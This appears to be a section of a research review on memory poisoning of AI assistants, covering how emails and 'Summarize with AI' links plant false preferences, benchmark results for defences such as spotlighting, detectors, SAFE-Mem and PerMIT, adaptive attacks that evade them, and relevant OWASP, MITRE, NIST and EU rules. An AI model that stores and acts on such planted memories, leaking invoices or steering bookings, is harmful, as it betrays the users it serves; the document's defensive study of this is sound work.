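Many incidents go unnoticed because the effect comes long after the cause. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that makes an agent store a false preference for forwarding invoices to a certain address. The agent could then leak every later invoice, and an investigator would have to trace the leak back to an old email.

A biased recommendation is harder still to recognise, because nothing visibly goes wrong. Even if the traveller found the sentence about Corvane Travel, she could not be sure that it had influenced a booking, since the assistant might have suggested the firm anyway. She would have to repeat her request several times with the sentence stored and several times without it, because the answers vary. Few people are likely to do this or to check their stored memories regularly. Microsoft says that users may not realise what has happened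 and would not know how to check, but it cites no survey or measurement.

The evidence is also divided between companies. Microsoft gives security teams search queries that find suspicious links in emails and Teams messages and show who clicked them. A click does not prove that an assistant stored anything, and the assistant's provider usually holds the record of what was stored. The queries look for words such as "remember", "future" and "cite", so they would flag an innocent request for a summary that cites its sources and miss a request to remember a firm if it used different words. Providers could do better by counting how often a prompt from a link leads to a new memory. Microsoft could presumably do this for Copilot, but its post includes no such figure. With an agent like OpenClaw, the records are on each owner's computer, and there may be no central log.

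Public incident databases can also introduce errors. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) attributes the practice to more than 50 companies, but that figure appears to be the number of prompts. The database also gives the whole study a single entry, while another entry might describe one infected laptop, so the number of entries cannot show how many people these attacks have affected.

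## Tests of defences

A false preference can go unnoticed for months, so most defences try to stop it before it affects an answer. In the traveller's case, defences could act at five points. A filter could keep the sentence about Corvane Travel out of her memory. The memory system could store the sentence with a label giving its source. The retrieval step could withhold it when she asks for a flight, and a later check could stop the booking. Once she discovered the sentence, a repair process could remove it and everything the assistant had derived from it.

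### Before writing: instructions to the model

The simplest defence is an instruction in the system prompt to ignore any request in a document to save memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested such an instruction and three stronger defences on assistants with a memory tool. In optimised hardening, software repeatedly rewrites the instruction to resist attacks that evade it. Spotlighting puts tags around outside text and tells the model not to form memories from anything inside them. The third combines the simple instruction with spotlighting.

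The researchers tested each defence against their ordinary attack and an adapted one. To adapt the attack, they searched again for effective wording, with access to the defended prompt's format. The table gives write rates for behaviour goals in per cent, with the ordinary attack before the slash and the adapted attack after it.

| Model | No defence | Simple instruction | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Instruction and spotlighting |
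|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

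Testing a defence against only the ordinary attack can mislead. On Kimi K2.6, optimised hardening and spotlighting had similar write rates under that attack, 6.2% and 4.8%. Under the adapted attack, the write rate was 64.6% with optimised hardening and 3.2% with spotlighting. Optimised hardening was the better choice for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the adapted attack still succeeded in 25.2% of cases (the paper's text gives 21.8%). No single prompt was best for every model, so a developer who changes the model has to test the defence again.

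In several cells the adapted attack did worse than the ordinary one, so the search did not find the best available wording. The higher figure in each pair is the better guide to the risk, because a real attacker could use whichever version worked. A longer search might raise that figure further.

Pulipaka and colleagues checked that the simple and optimised instructions did not stop models from saving what users directly asked them to save. Spotlighting may have another drawback, because the model is instructed to form no memories from outside text. The traveller's assistant would ignore Corvane Travel's email, but it would also learn nothing from her real agency's confirmations.

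### Before writing: detectors

A detector inspects text separately and blocks or cleans whatever looks hostile. Dash and colleagues used MPBench to test four detectors designed for prompt injection, then retrained or adapted three of them using examples of memory poisoning. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Hostile texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
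|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 0.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 5.33 | 48.33 | 46.66 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 53.33 | 28.86 | 10.74 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 45.00 | 68.33 | 28.34 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 8.67 | 72.78 | 43.33 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 1.00 | 84.44 | 42.50 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 2.67 | 74.45 | 42.34 |

PromptArmor did best, with the help of a language model of 70 billion parameters. Its overall catch rate of 67.67% matches a test set in which about 60% of the attacks had a strong signal:

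0.6 × 84.44 + 0.4 × 42.50 ≈ 67.7

An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid commands and send only plausible statements, in which case the relevant figure is 42.50%.

Retraining cut CommandSans's false alarms from 45.00% to 8.67%. After retraining, PIGuard caught many more weak-signal attacks, though slightly fewer strong-signal ones. But no retrained detector caught as many as half of the weak-signal attacks. Dash and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any pattern for a detector to learn in hostile text that looks legitimate. For example, "The user books through Corvane Travel" is true of some customers but false of the traveller, and a detector cannot learn from more training examples which of them it is dealing with.

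Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is a burden when attacks are rare. If one in 1,000 documents were hostile (an invented figure), the share of PromptArmor's alarms that were justified would be

(0.001 × 0.6767) / (0.001 × 0.6767 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.063

About 15 of every 16 alarms would concern harmless text. A user who saw them all would soon stop reading them.

Pulipaka and colleagues report better results for detection. Their best document scanner scored above 0.96 at locating the hostile passage. Linear probes and similar classifiers that read the model's activations often scored above 0.95 at separating poisoned from clean documents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies are compatible, since Pulipaka and colleagues' attack contains instructions to store a memory that a detector can look for. The probes require access to the model's internals, and a probe trained on one model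 performed at chance on another until the researchers aligned the two models' activations.

### Before writing: rules about what to save

A system can check each entry the assistant proposes to save, rather than the document. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) designed a defence of this kind, AM-Sentry, in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, for office assistants that read emails and calendar invitations. They first attacked five memory systems, each running on four models, with 16 scenarios. Without a defence, the systems stored the hostile content in about 98% of cases, and it changed the agent's behaviour in about 60%.

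AM-Sentry offers three saving policies. The loosest asks a language model whether the information is likely to be useful later. The middle policy has the model score an entry from 0 to 1 for future usefulness u, trustworthiness r, type t and identifiable origin o. Ordinary program code then computes

U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t × (1 − o)

and saves the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. V is meant as a measure of danger. Instructions have a type score of 1.0, workflows 0.7, preferences 0.5, contact details 0.1 and facts 0.

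With these numbers, the danger test never rejects a preference, because V cannot exceed 0.5 even if the sender is unknown. Whether the assistant saves the sentence about Corvane Travel therefore depends on U. If the model considers the entry moderately useful (0.5), U is 0.3 when it judges the information untrustworthy and 0.5 when it gives a medium score for trust, so the outcome depends on one uncertain judgement about trust. The danger test also cannot reject false contact details, although Torres and colleagues illustrate their attack with an email announcing a colleague's new address.

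The strictest policy scores each entry on seven criteria, including sensitivity, source and conflict with other memories. It rejects an entry outright if its vulnerability score is too low, and a second model checks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the model that does the scoring. The scoring guidance gives the lowest vulnerability score to anything that could change the agent's behaviour. Taken literally, this would also exclude the traveller's preference for an aisle seat, because a preference is only useful if it changes what the assistant does.

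A retrieval screen, which can accompany any of the policies, drops memories that are irrelevant, contain directives from untrusted sources, make unverifiable outside claims or contradict trusted information. Torres and colleagues conclude that AM-Sentry greatly reduces the attack's success with minimal loss of usefulness. They measured usefulness over a simulated working week in which deadlines and contact details changed, which is a demanding test because a genuine change of address looks much like the attack.

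None of these studies tested Agent Memory Guard, OWASP's tool for protecting agents' memory. Before relying on it, a developer would need to know how many plain false statements it catches, how often it blocks harmless statements, and how well it works against an attacker who has studied its rules.

### In storage: labels that limit what an entry can do

Another group of defences relies on who had the authority to establish a claim. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, give every stored claim three labels. The *kind* describes how much the claim would bind the assistant if it adopted it:

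description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description only reports what a source said, an attribute is a fact about someone, and a permission changes what the assistant may do. The *authority* label is the strongest of these three that the source may establish, and *scope* is the person to whom that authority applies. The traveller's own messages can establish all three, but only for her. An email or web page can establish only a description.

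Suppose that an email from Corvane Travel says she prefers to book through the firm. SAFE-Mem would handle it in four steps:

1. **Label the source.** The software records that the sentence arrived in an email. The model classifies the claim c as a preference, κ(c), but the email's authority α(c) covers only descriptions. The system uses the lower of the two, λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c)), so the sentence counts as a description.
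2. **Carry the label through summarisation.** If the assistant later condenses the email and some of her messages into one note, each claim extracted from the mixture inherits the lowest authority present. Rewording the claim cannot raise it.
3. **Compare it with the request.** When she asks for a flight with her usual agency, the model decides from her request alone that the answer needs a preference. The system withholds the sentence because a description is too weak. If she asks what Corvane Travel's email said, the system supplies it.
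4. **Check the action.** If the assistant still tries to book with the firm, the system looks for the source of the name. It does not occur in her request and appears only in entries with too little authority, so the system refuses the tool call.

She can raise the claim's level by asking the assistant to remember that she books with Corvane Travel. Only her own sentences count as such a request, so a line in the email that imitates one has no effect.

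Li and colleagues compared this design with six others on MPBench. They define the attack success rate as the share of cases in which the later answer endorses or acts on the planted memory, which is close to an end-to-end rate. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, in per cent.

| Defence | Attack success | Requests to remember honoured | Suggested claims not asserted | Accuracy on LoCoMo |
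|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 79.5 | 36.5 | 39.5 |
| A-MemGuard | 41.0 | 73.5 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| RandEC | 27.3 | 72.3 | 39.4 | 38.6 |
| MemLineage | 45.4 | 81.1 | 37.1 | 39.5 |
| TMA-NM | 2.4 | 9.6 | 94.7 | 39.5 |
| SAFE-Mem | 6.2 | 85.9 | 50.6 | 54.6 |

A-MemGuard checks whether retrieved memories agree, and RandEC assesses the text. MemLineage uses an entry's ancestry to restrict sensitive actions, which does little to protect answers. TMA-NM permanently ties an entry's authority to its origin. As tested here, it withheld everything derived from outside content and blocked the most attacks. However, the assistant honoured only 9.6% of users' requests to remember something, because most of these requests arrived with a document or email and TMA-NM discarded the whole record. SAFE-Mem kept the user's own sentences and restricted the rest.

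LoCoMo tests how well assistants answer questions about long conversations. SAFE-Mem's gain on LoCoMo comes from its richer store, which keeps people's original wording. Without the labels, the same store scored 58.4% on LoCoMo but let through 62.3% of the MPBench attacks, so the labels provide the security and lower accuracy by about four points.

The column on suggested claims covers harmless cases in which a document only suggests something about the user. Even with SAFE-Mem, the assistant asserted the suggestion as fact in about half of these cases. An assistant can therefore resist most deliberate attacks and still draw false conclusions about its user from ordinary documents.

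With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE-Mem stored the planted memory in 57.6% of attack cases but loaded it for the attacker's chosen request in 2.8%, while an undefended assistant loaded it in 55.7%. Li and colleagues also rewrote every attack to target one part of the design. The most effective rewrite, a forged request to remember the content, raised success against the undefended assistant from 49.8% to 63.4%, but against SAFE-Mem only from 6.2% to 7.6%. Using five paraphrases of the same claim did not raise success against SAFE-Mem, but raised it to 68.1% against A-MemGuard because the copies became the consensus. The rewrites followed fixed templates, so this test was easier for a defence to pass than Pulipaka and colleagues' automated search.

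The scope label matters when people share a memory. In a test with medical records, Li and colleagues used the MINJA attack to make an assistant retrieve the wrong patient's data. The assistant drafted code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but SAFE-Mem blocked every attempt to run it. Without the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it lost 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

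These labels depend on the software recording how each sentence arrived. A simple record would give the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons the traveller's full authority, so developers would have to treat linked prompts as a separate, untrusted channel. The labels also do not show whether a statement is true. If a web page falsely claims that Corvane Travel has the lowest fares, the assistant may still repeat the claim as a report of what the page said.

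### At retrieval: what defences cost when nobody is attacking

A defence has to process everything an assistant reads, and nearly all of it is harmless. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the downsides of this processing using 255 questions and five LoCoMo conversations, each cut to 150 turns. All conditions used the same model, memory software and questions, and each was run three times.

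| Defence | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens | Harmless material blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for eight suspicious text patterns | +0.7 | 0% | None |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | 0% | None |
| Model screens each turn before writing | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Model screens each memory at retrieval | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories judged |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns; 1.3% of memories judged |

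Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, but the margins of error range from 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a small loss is possible. He does not count the gain of 4.7 points as a benefit. Blocking one turn changes which memories the software extracts afterwards, and even the provenance check, which blocked nothing, changed the score for one conversation by 9 points.

The provenance check blocked nothing because LoCoMo does not record where a turn came from, and the software treated every turn as the user's own. The test therefore measured no loss of performance, but it does not show how much a working provenance system would cause. The comparison by Li and colleagues gives a better idea of the range of losses, from most requested memories with TMA-NM to a few points of accuracy with SAFE-Mem.

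Accuracy also doesn't capture some of the harm. The retrieval screen withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In a blind audit of 50 withheld memories, only two gave any reason for suspicion. Another 26 were relevant to the question, though withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. The screen checks each memory without access to the question or the original conversation, and it can make the same mistake each time the memory is retrieved. The traveller would not notice most of these losses, but one of them might be the note about her diet.

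A fair test has to run the protected and unprotected assistants on the same model. In an earlier version of the study, the retrieval screen appeared to reduce accuracy by 4.4 points, but the screen and the answers it affected ran on a different model from the undefended baseline. When Bhowmik added a baseline on the same model, the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 were within the margin of error.

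These were minimal versions of each defence, and others can reduce performance more. In tests by Li and colleagues, A-MemGuard reduced GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy on LoCoMo from 50.2% to 38.1%. Bhowmik cites an experiment in which a prompt-injection detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### Before an action: what PerMIT proves

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, aim for a mathematical guarantee. They divide the assistant into a protected model, which plans and calls tools but cannot read untrusted memory, and a reader, which can search that memory but has no tools. If the reader finds the sentence about Corvane Travel, the protected model receives only a *handle*, a reference that reveals nothing about the content. The protected model must go through a confirmation gate to see the text or pass it to a sensitive tool. The gate displays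 the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model decides whether to approve the request.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. *Action integrity* means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something she approved, character for character, for that tool. *Reasoning integrity* limits how hidden text can influence the assistant. Consider two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user inputs, the same trusted starting state and the same random choices, but with different untrusted memories. DT is everything that the interface displays, including the decisions at the gate, and Beh is everything the protected model does:

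DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

The assistant behaves the same way whenever the interface displays the same things, so a planted sentence can affect it only through something the interface shows. Jiang and colleagues used Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument, to check the core of both proofs in the single-user case.

The proofs assume that the software labels text by its true source, never alters stored blocks, displays content faithfully and provides no way to bypass the interface. A malicious program that rewrote the memory files, as in Cisco's MemoryTrap, would violate these assumptions. The proofs also treat anything the user types or approves as trusted.

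If the traveller mistakenly approves the sentence about Corvane Travel, both theorems remain true but no longer protect her from it. In PerMIT, "trusted" means she authorised the value, whether or not it is correct. The mistake can also last, because an approval covers every later use of the same value with the same tool, whatever the purpose, date or other details of the call. After she approves "Corvane Travel" for one flight to Oslo, she might never see another prompt about the firm. An assistant could also combine a recipient approved for one payment with an amount approved for another, and make a transfer she never considered as a whole.

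The experiments used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory until a later session. Attacks succeeded in 0 to 10% of cases, depending on the model, when the gate approved everything, and in none when a language model decided what the gate approved. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 add little, because no attack on it succeeded even without a defence. Those for Kimi K2.5 are more informative, because attacks on it succeeded in 80% of cases with ordinary retrieval and no defence.

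When the gate's decisions were correct, Kimi K2.5 scored 90 out of 100 on a measure of usefulness that penalises weakness in any of seven memory skills. Its score fell to 50 when a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, made the decisions. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could search for text that makes such a model decide wrongly. That kind of search defeated optimised hardening on Kimi K2.6.

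PerMIT can also pool approvals, so that an entry approved by enough users becomes available to others without a new prompt. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a poisoned entry would get through in at most 0.896% of attempts, given their assumptions about how often honest reviewers notice poison. The risk is higher if reviewers make the same mistakes. Pooling suits shared knowledge, such as how to repair a phone connection, but it cannot settle whether the traveller uses Corvane Travel, because other people's approvals are not evidence of her preferences.

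### Before an answer: stored claims and supported claims

He and Yu's system checks claims about the user when the assistant is about to state them. Each claim has a role, such as an observed event, a report by an identified person or an unverified retrieval, and summarising an unverified retrieval never turns it into one of the first two. Before the assistant tells the traveller "you prefer Corvane Travel", the system looks for an acceptable, current source that supports the claim and may be disclosed. If it finds none, it blocks the sentence or has the assistant say that it has no record of such a preference.

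In the 24 hand-written cases, the system released none of the 19 unsafe statements without qualification and kept all five legitimate ones. A simpler rule that looked only at source tags released 18 of the 19. This suggests that recording a source achieves little unless a rule determines what that source can justify. But the test program received claims in a structured form, so it did not have to find them in ordinary prose, where a statement about the user can be implicit. The guarantee holds only if the system finds every claim.

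The check also covers only statements about the assistant, the user and their relationships, so it does not cover "Corvane Travel has a good fare to Oslo". The assistant could recommend the firm because of the false entry without claiming that the traveller prefers it.

| | SAFE-Mem | PerMIT | Typed provenance (He and Yu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Which entries can support an answer or tool call | Which untrusted values reach the planning model or a sensitive tool | Which statements about the user the assistant can make |
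| Main assumptions | Correct records of how text arrived; correct reading of the request | Correct source labels, faithful displays and no route around the interface | Complete detection of statements; correct rules about support |
| Evidence | Attack tests with four models, including rewritten attacks | Machine-checked proofs; attack tests with four models | A conditional proof; 24 cases written by hand |
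| Effect of a false entry that the user confirms | It gains the authority she gave it | It counts as trusted for that tool from then on | It can support the claim that she said it, which is different from its being true |

SAFE-Mem currently has the most relevant test results for a personal assistant that reads email. PerMIT offers a stronger guarantee for payments and other sensitive actions, as long as the person who decides whether to allow them makes good decisions.

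### Confirmation prompts and user review

How well a user can judge an entry depends on what it is about. The traveller would probably recognise the preference for Corvane Travel as false, but she would be less able to judge a planted claim that her hotel's network requires her to enter her password on a certain page. A confirmation prompt is therefore a good defence against false personal preferences but a weak one against false technical claims.

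The confirmation prompt has to be separate from the conversation. Rehberger's attack on Gemini and the conditional attacks in MPBench exploited an ordinary "yes" that the user meant as an answer to something else. SAFE-Mem has a related weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. If the assistant suggests remembering a web page's recommendation and the user agrees, the recommendation gains the user's authority. A separate window that shows the proposed entry, its source and what it will affect would make users less likely to approve an entry by mistake. "Corvane Travel's email says that you prefer this firm. Save this as your preference?" is much easier to answer than "Update memory?"

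Frequent prompts may lead people to approve without reading. In a simulated community of 120 users, PerMIT's shared approvals saved each user 2.36 decisions, or 38%, which implies about six decisions per user without sharing. The simulation used artificial reviewers with fixed error rates, and Jiang and colleagues call for measuring how much effort review takes people. Without such measurements, claims about how reliably users would catch false entries are guesses. Systems could reduce the burden by asking for approval only when outside text would become a preference, rule or permission, and again before an irreversible action.

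Reviewing saved entries later is less dependable because the user has to remember to do it, and the product has to show everything that can influence an answer, which ChatGPT's summary does not. Review would be more useful if each entry showed its source and date. For example, a user would be more likely to suspect a sentence about Corvane Travel if it were labelled "from an email, 3 March".

### After discovery: finding and repairing the damage

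Suppose the traveller finds the false preference in July, four months after the email arrived. By then the assistant has booked a flight with Corvane Travel, saved a note about the booking and written a summary calling the firm her usual agency. Deleting the original sentence would leave the note and the summary in place, and the assistant could still retrieve them.

The simplest remedy is a *rollback*, which restores a copy of the memory saved before the email arrived. This requires having such a copy and knowing reliably when the attack happened. A rollback also erases everything true that the assistant has learned since then, perhaps including an allergy she mentioned in May.

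He and Yu describe a more selective repair. The system marks the email as revoked, then reconsiders every claim that depended on it. A claim v may have several alternative sets of support, 𝔇(v). It survives only if at least one complete set D still satisfies the rules and contains nothing revoked:

v survives ⇔ there is a D in 𝔇(v) that satisfies the rules and contains no revoked source

If the email is the only reason the summary calls Corvane Travel her usual agency, that claim loses its support. If she had also told the assistant in June that she liked the firm, her statement could still support a preference for it. The system keeps the revoked entries in its history so that an investigator can see what happened, but no longer uses them as evidence.

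The booking itself is harder to deal with because it really took place, and the payment record is a genuine source that nobody has reason to revoke. A background process could later use her past bookings to infer again that she prefers Corvane Travel, this time from accurate data. To prevent this, the system needs a record that the false preference was in the model's context when it made the booking. SAFE-Mem provides part of this record by storing an assistant's answers as claims derived from the context that produced them. A repair tool could then exclude the affected bookings when it infers her habits, while keeping them as evidence of where she flew.

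There is little evidence on how well these defences work. He and Yu's test program does not follow the full chain of sources, so their repair method exists only as a specification. *Mem-SecBench* (2026), a benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, tracks poisoned memories from storage to consequences and repair. A good test of repair would measure how many entries derived from the poisoned memory survive, how many true entries the user loses and whether the attacker's preference reappears after further use. It would also have to cover effects outside memory, since restoring a profile does not reverse a fare payment or recall an email that the assistant has already sent.

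## What security frameworks and laws require

The developer of the traveller's assistant can choose among many defences, but whether she has to use any of them depends on a mix of voluntary guidance, technical standards and European law. How much each text helps her depends on whether it names the user model or memory as something to protect, which attacks it covers, which controls it specifies, and whether anyone has to comply or checks that they do. The voluntary texts are the most specific about memory, while the binding ones hardly mention it. EU data protection law probably still covers the false sentence about Corvane Travel.

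### Risk lists and attack catalogues

OWASP publishes widely used risk lists for AI, which rank the problems that deserve attention and suggest remedies. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains an attack catalogue called ATLAS. It describes the methods attackers use and gives each one an identifier, so that investigators at different companies can tell when they have seen the same method.

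OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (February 2025) listed memory poisoning first among its threats to AI agents, as T1. It recommended checking content before storing it, separating sessions, and keeping snapshots so that memory can be rolled back. In one of its scenarios, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent's memory records charter flights as free. The victim is the company selling the flights, rather than the user as in the traveller's case.

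In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a Top 10 for agentic applications, which more than 100 experts helped write. The list has a separate entry for the problem, ASI06, "Memory and Context Poisoning", with nine prevention guidelines. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, the software developer Velida went through them one by one for Biotrackr, a health-tracking assistant he built. The table applies six of them to the traveller's profile.

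| ASI06 guideline | Likely effect on the sentence about Corvane Travel |
|---|---|
| Encrypt stored data and limit access to it | None; encryption protects the false entry along with the true ones |
| Scan new entries before saving them | Depends on the scanner; one that looks for commands would miss a plain statement |
| Separate users and subjects | Keeps the entry out of other people's profiles, but not out of hers |
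| Accept only authenticated sources and limit retention | Could exclude the email, or let the entry expire |
| Record sources and look for suspicious changes | Would show that the entry came from an email; one new preference is not suspicious in itself |
| Stop the agent from saving its own output as trusted memory | Would stop a note about a booking from reinforcing the preference |

Biotrackr already met some of the guidelines. It encrypted conversations, stored each session separately and kept raw tool results out of the saved history. But it saved messages without scanning them, and its conversations never expired. For scanning, Velida suggested a filter for phrases such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The filter would stop crude attacks but let through the sentence about Corvane Travel. The guideline on scanning, as he quotes it, sets no minimum catch rate, so a developer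 could follow it and still store most false preferences.

For the second gap, he suggested deleting conversations after 90 days. If the same rule applied to the traveller's memory, an entry from 3 March would expire on 1 June, before she discovered it in July. But the January note that she is a vegetarian would expire even earlier. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists a measure that lets only unverified entries lose influence over time, which would preserve the note about her diet if she had confirmed it.

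OWASP's older Top 10 for language model applications has two related entries. "Data and model poisoning" mainly covers corrupted training data, and "Vector and embedding weaknesses" covers databases used for similarity search. The second entry would apply to the traveller's assistant if it searched its memory of her by similarity, but not if it loaded that memory in full from a text file, even though the false sentence would do the same harm in both cases.

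The third edition of this list came out in August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the list's prompt injection entry now includes attacks that persist in memory. OWASP therefore classifies a planted instruction as prompt injection in one list and as a separate risk, ASI06, in the other, so its guidance doesn't settle whether memory poisoning is a distinct kind of attack. A misleading booking confirmation fits ASI06 better because it contains no instruction.

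For the new edition, OWASP (2026) compared experts' rankings with data from thousands of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection stayed first despite relatively few recorded incidents. Experts' judgement is useful because incident counts are a particularly poor guide to attacks on memory, which often go unnoticed, but it does not measure how often such attacks happen.

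MITRE's ATLAS comes closest to describing the traveller's problem. Its entry *Memory* (AML.T0080.000) covers attackers who change a language model's memory so that the change affects later chats. It describes memory as a "user-specific database" and uses a request to remember a preference as its example. The broader technique, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, also includes text that influences only the rest of one conversation. According to *Memory*, attackers change the memory through direct or indirect prompt injection. A false booking confirmation that contains no instructions fits the entry's general definition but not its description of the method.

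In its study of "Summarize with AI" buttons, Microsoft assigned each click three identifiers: one for following a malicious link, one for prompt injection and one for the change to memory. When other companies report attacks with the same identifiers, their cases can be compared with Microsoft's, but only if someone notices the attacks.

The ATLAS catalogue offers less help with prevention. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists one mitigation for the memory technique. It gives the technique's maturity as "demonstrated", which is below the ATLAS rating for techniques that real attackers have used successfully. The "demonstrated" rating is consistent with the public evidence, which includes many attempts to plant memories but no identified user whose assistant acted on one. MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, connects attacks to the files, accounts and other digital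 objects they affect, but MITRE has not yet defined an object for the memory technique.

OWASP lists and ATLAS entries are voluntary, and neither OWASP nor MITRE, which runs ATLAS, certifies products against them. Customers can still ask a supplier how it deals with ASI06. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which it describes as a step towards enforcing rules while an agent is running.

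### Technical standards

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives organisations a consistent set of terms for attacks, which it sorts by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. An email telling the traveller's assistant to save a false preference counts as indirect prompt injection that violates integrity. A false booking confirmation is harder to classify, because NIST's categories for poisoning mostly concern training. The taxonomy also discusses mitigations and their limits, but it creates no obligations.

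NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their information systems, but it is voluntary for private companies. An *overlay* is a selection of these controls adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as examples of the components these overlays protect. It doesn't list user memory, but the list is not exhaustive, and an overlay for agents could include it.

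Some controls in SP 800-53 would already suit the traveller's profile:

- SI-18 requires an organisation to check the accuracy of personal information and correct or delete what is wrong.
- AC-16 attaches security and privacy attributes to information. An attribute could record that a sentence came from an email and lacks the authority to establish a preference, much as SAFE-Mem's labels do.
- SI-7 detects unauthorised changes to software and information. It could catch a malicious program editing the memory file, but it would miss a false sentence that the assistant had saved in the usual way.

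An organisation still has to decide how to apply these controls to AI memory. It could carry out SI-18 by checking postal addresses in a customer database without reviewing what its assistant has inferred about those customers.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, is broader and sets minimum requirements for AI in general. Its predecessor contained 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions covering a system from design to retirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The threats listed in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, so the standard covers a hostile email better than a misleading one.

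UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reports that one principle in the earlier version was to "identify, track and protect assets". An operator who regards user memory as an asset would have to protect it under this principle, but one who lists only models, datasets and servers might overlook it, as might an auditor working from that list.

The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no associated directive or regulation. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has formally linked to a law, can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following EN 304 223 doesn't appear to allow that presumption under the AI Act, though it could still serve as evidence of good practice.

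### Developers' frontier safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026) set out how each company manages severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Their security measures are mainly meant to stop people from stealing model weights or misusing dangerous capabilities.

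These frameworks do not treat a user's stored memory as an asset in its own right. Some of their measures may protect it indirectly, because an intruder who cannot get into the company's servers cannot edit the traveller's profile there. But the frameworks set no target for how often a model saves false memories, and a model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still save the sentence about Corvane Travel every time.

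A framework about catastrophic risks can reasonably leave out travel preferences, and the gap matters only if nothing else covers them. Developers handle attacks on memory through product security, privacy rules and programmes for reporting flaws but, as OpenAI's response to Rehberger showed, they have not always classified these attacks as security vulnerabilities. If a company published a policy on attacks against user memory, researchers would know in advance which reports it will treat as vulnerabilities.

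### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, including those employers use to select staff and those banks use to assess creditworthiness. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. A memory planted by an attacker alters a system's outputs, so this general duty should cover it.

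The more specific list in Article 15(5) fits planted memories less well. It includes manipulation of the training dataset or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A false memory is not part of the training dataset, but it might count as a deceptive input when the system loads it, so whether the list applies is a matter of legal interpretation.

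Article 15(4) of the Act might also apply. It requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An assistant has such a loop if it books with Corvane Travel, records the booking and then treats the record as evidence that the user prefers Corvane. It is debatable whether saving notes counts as "learning", because the model's weights don't change.

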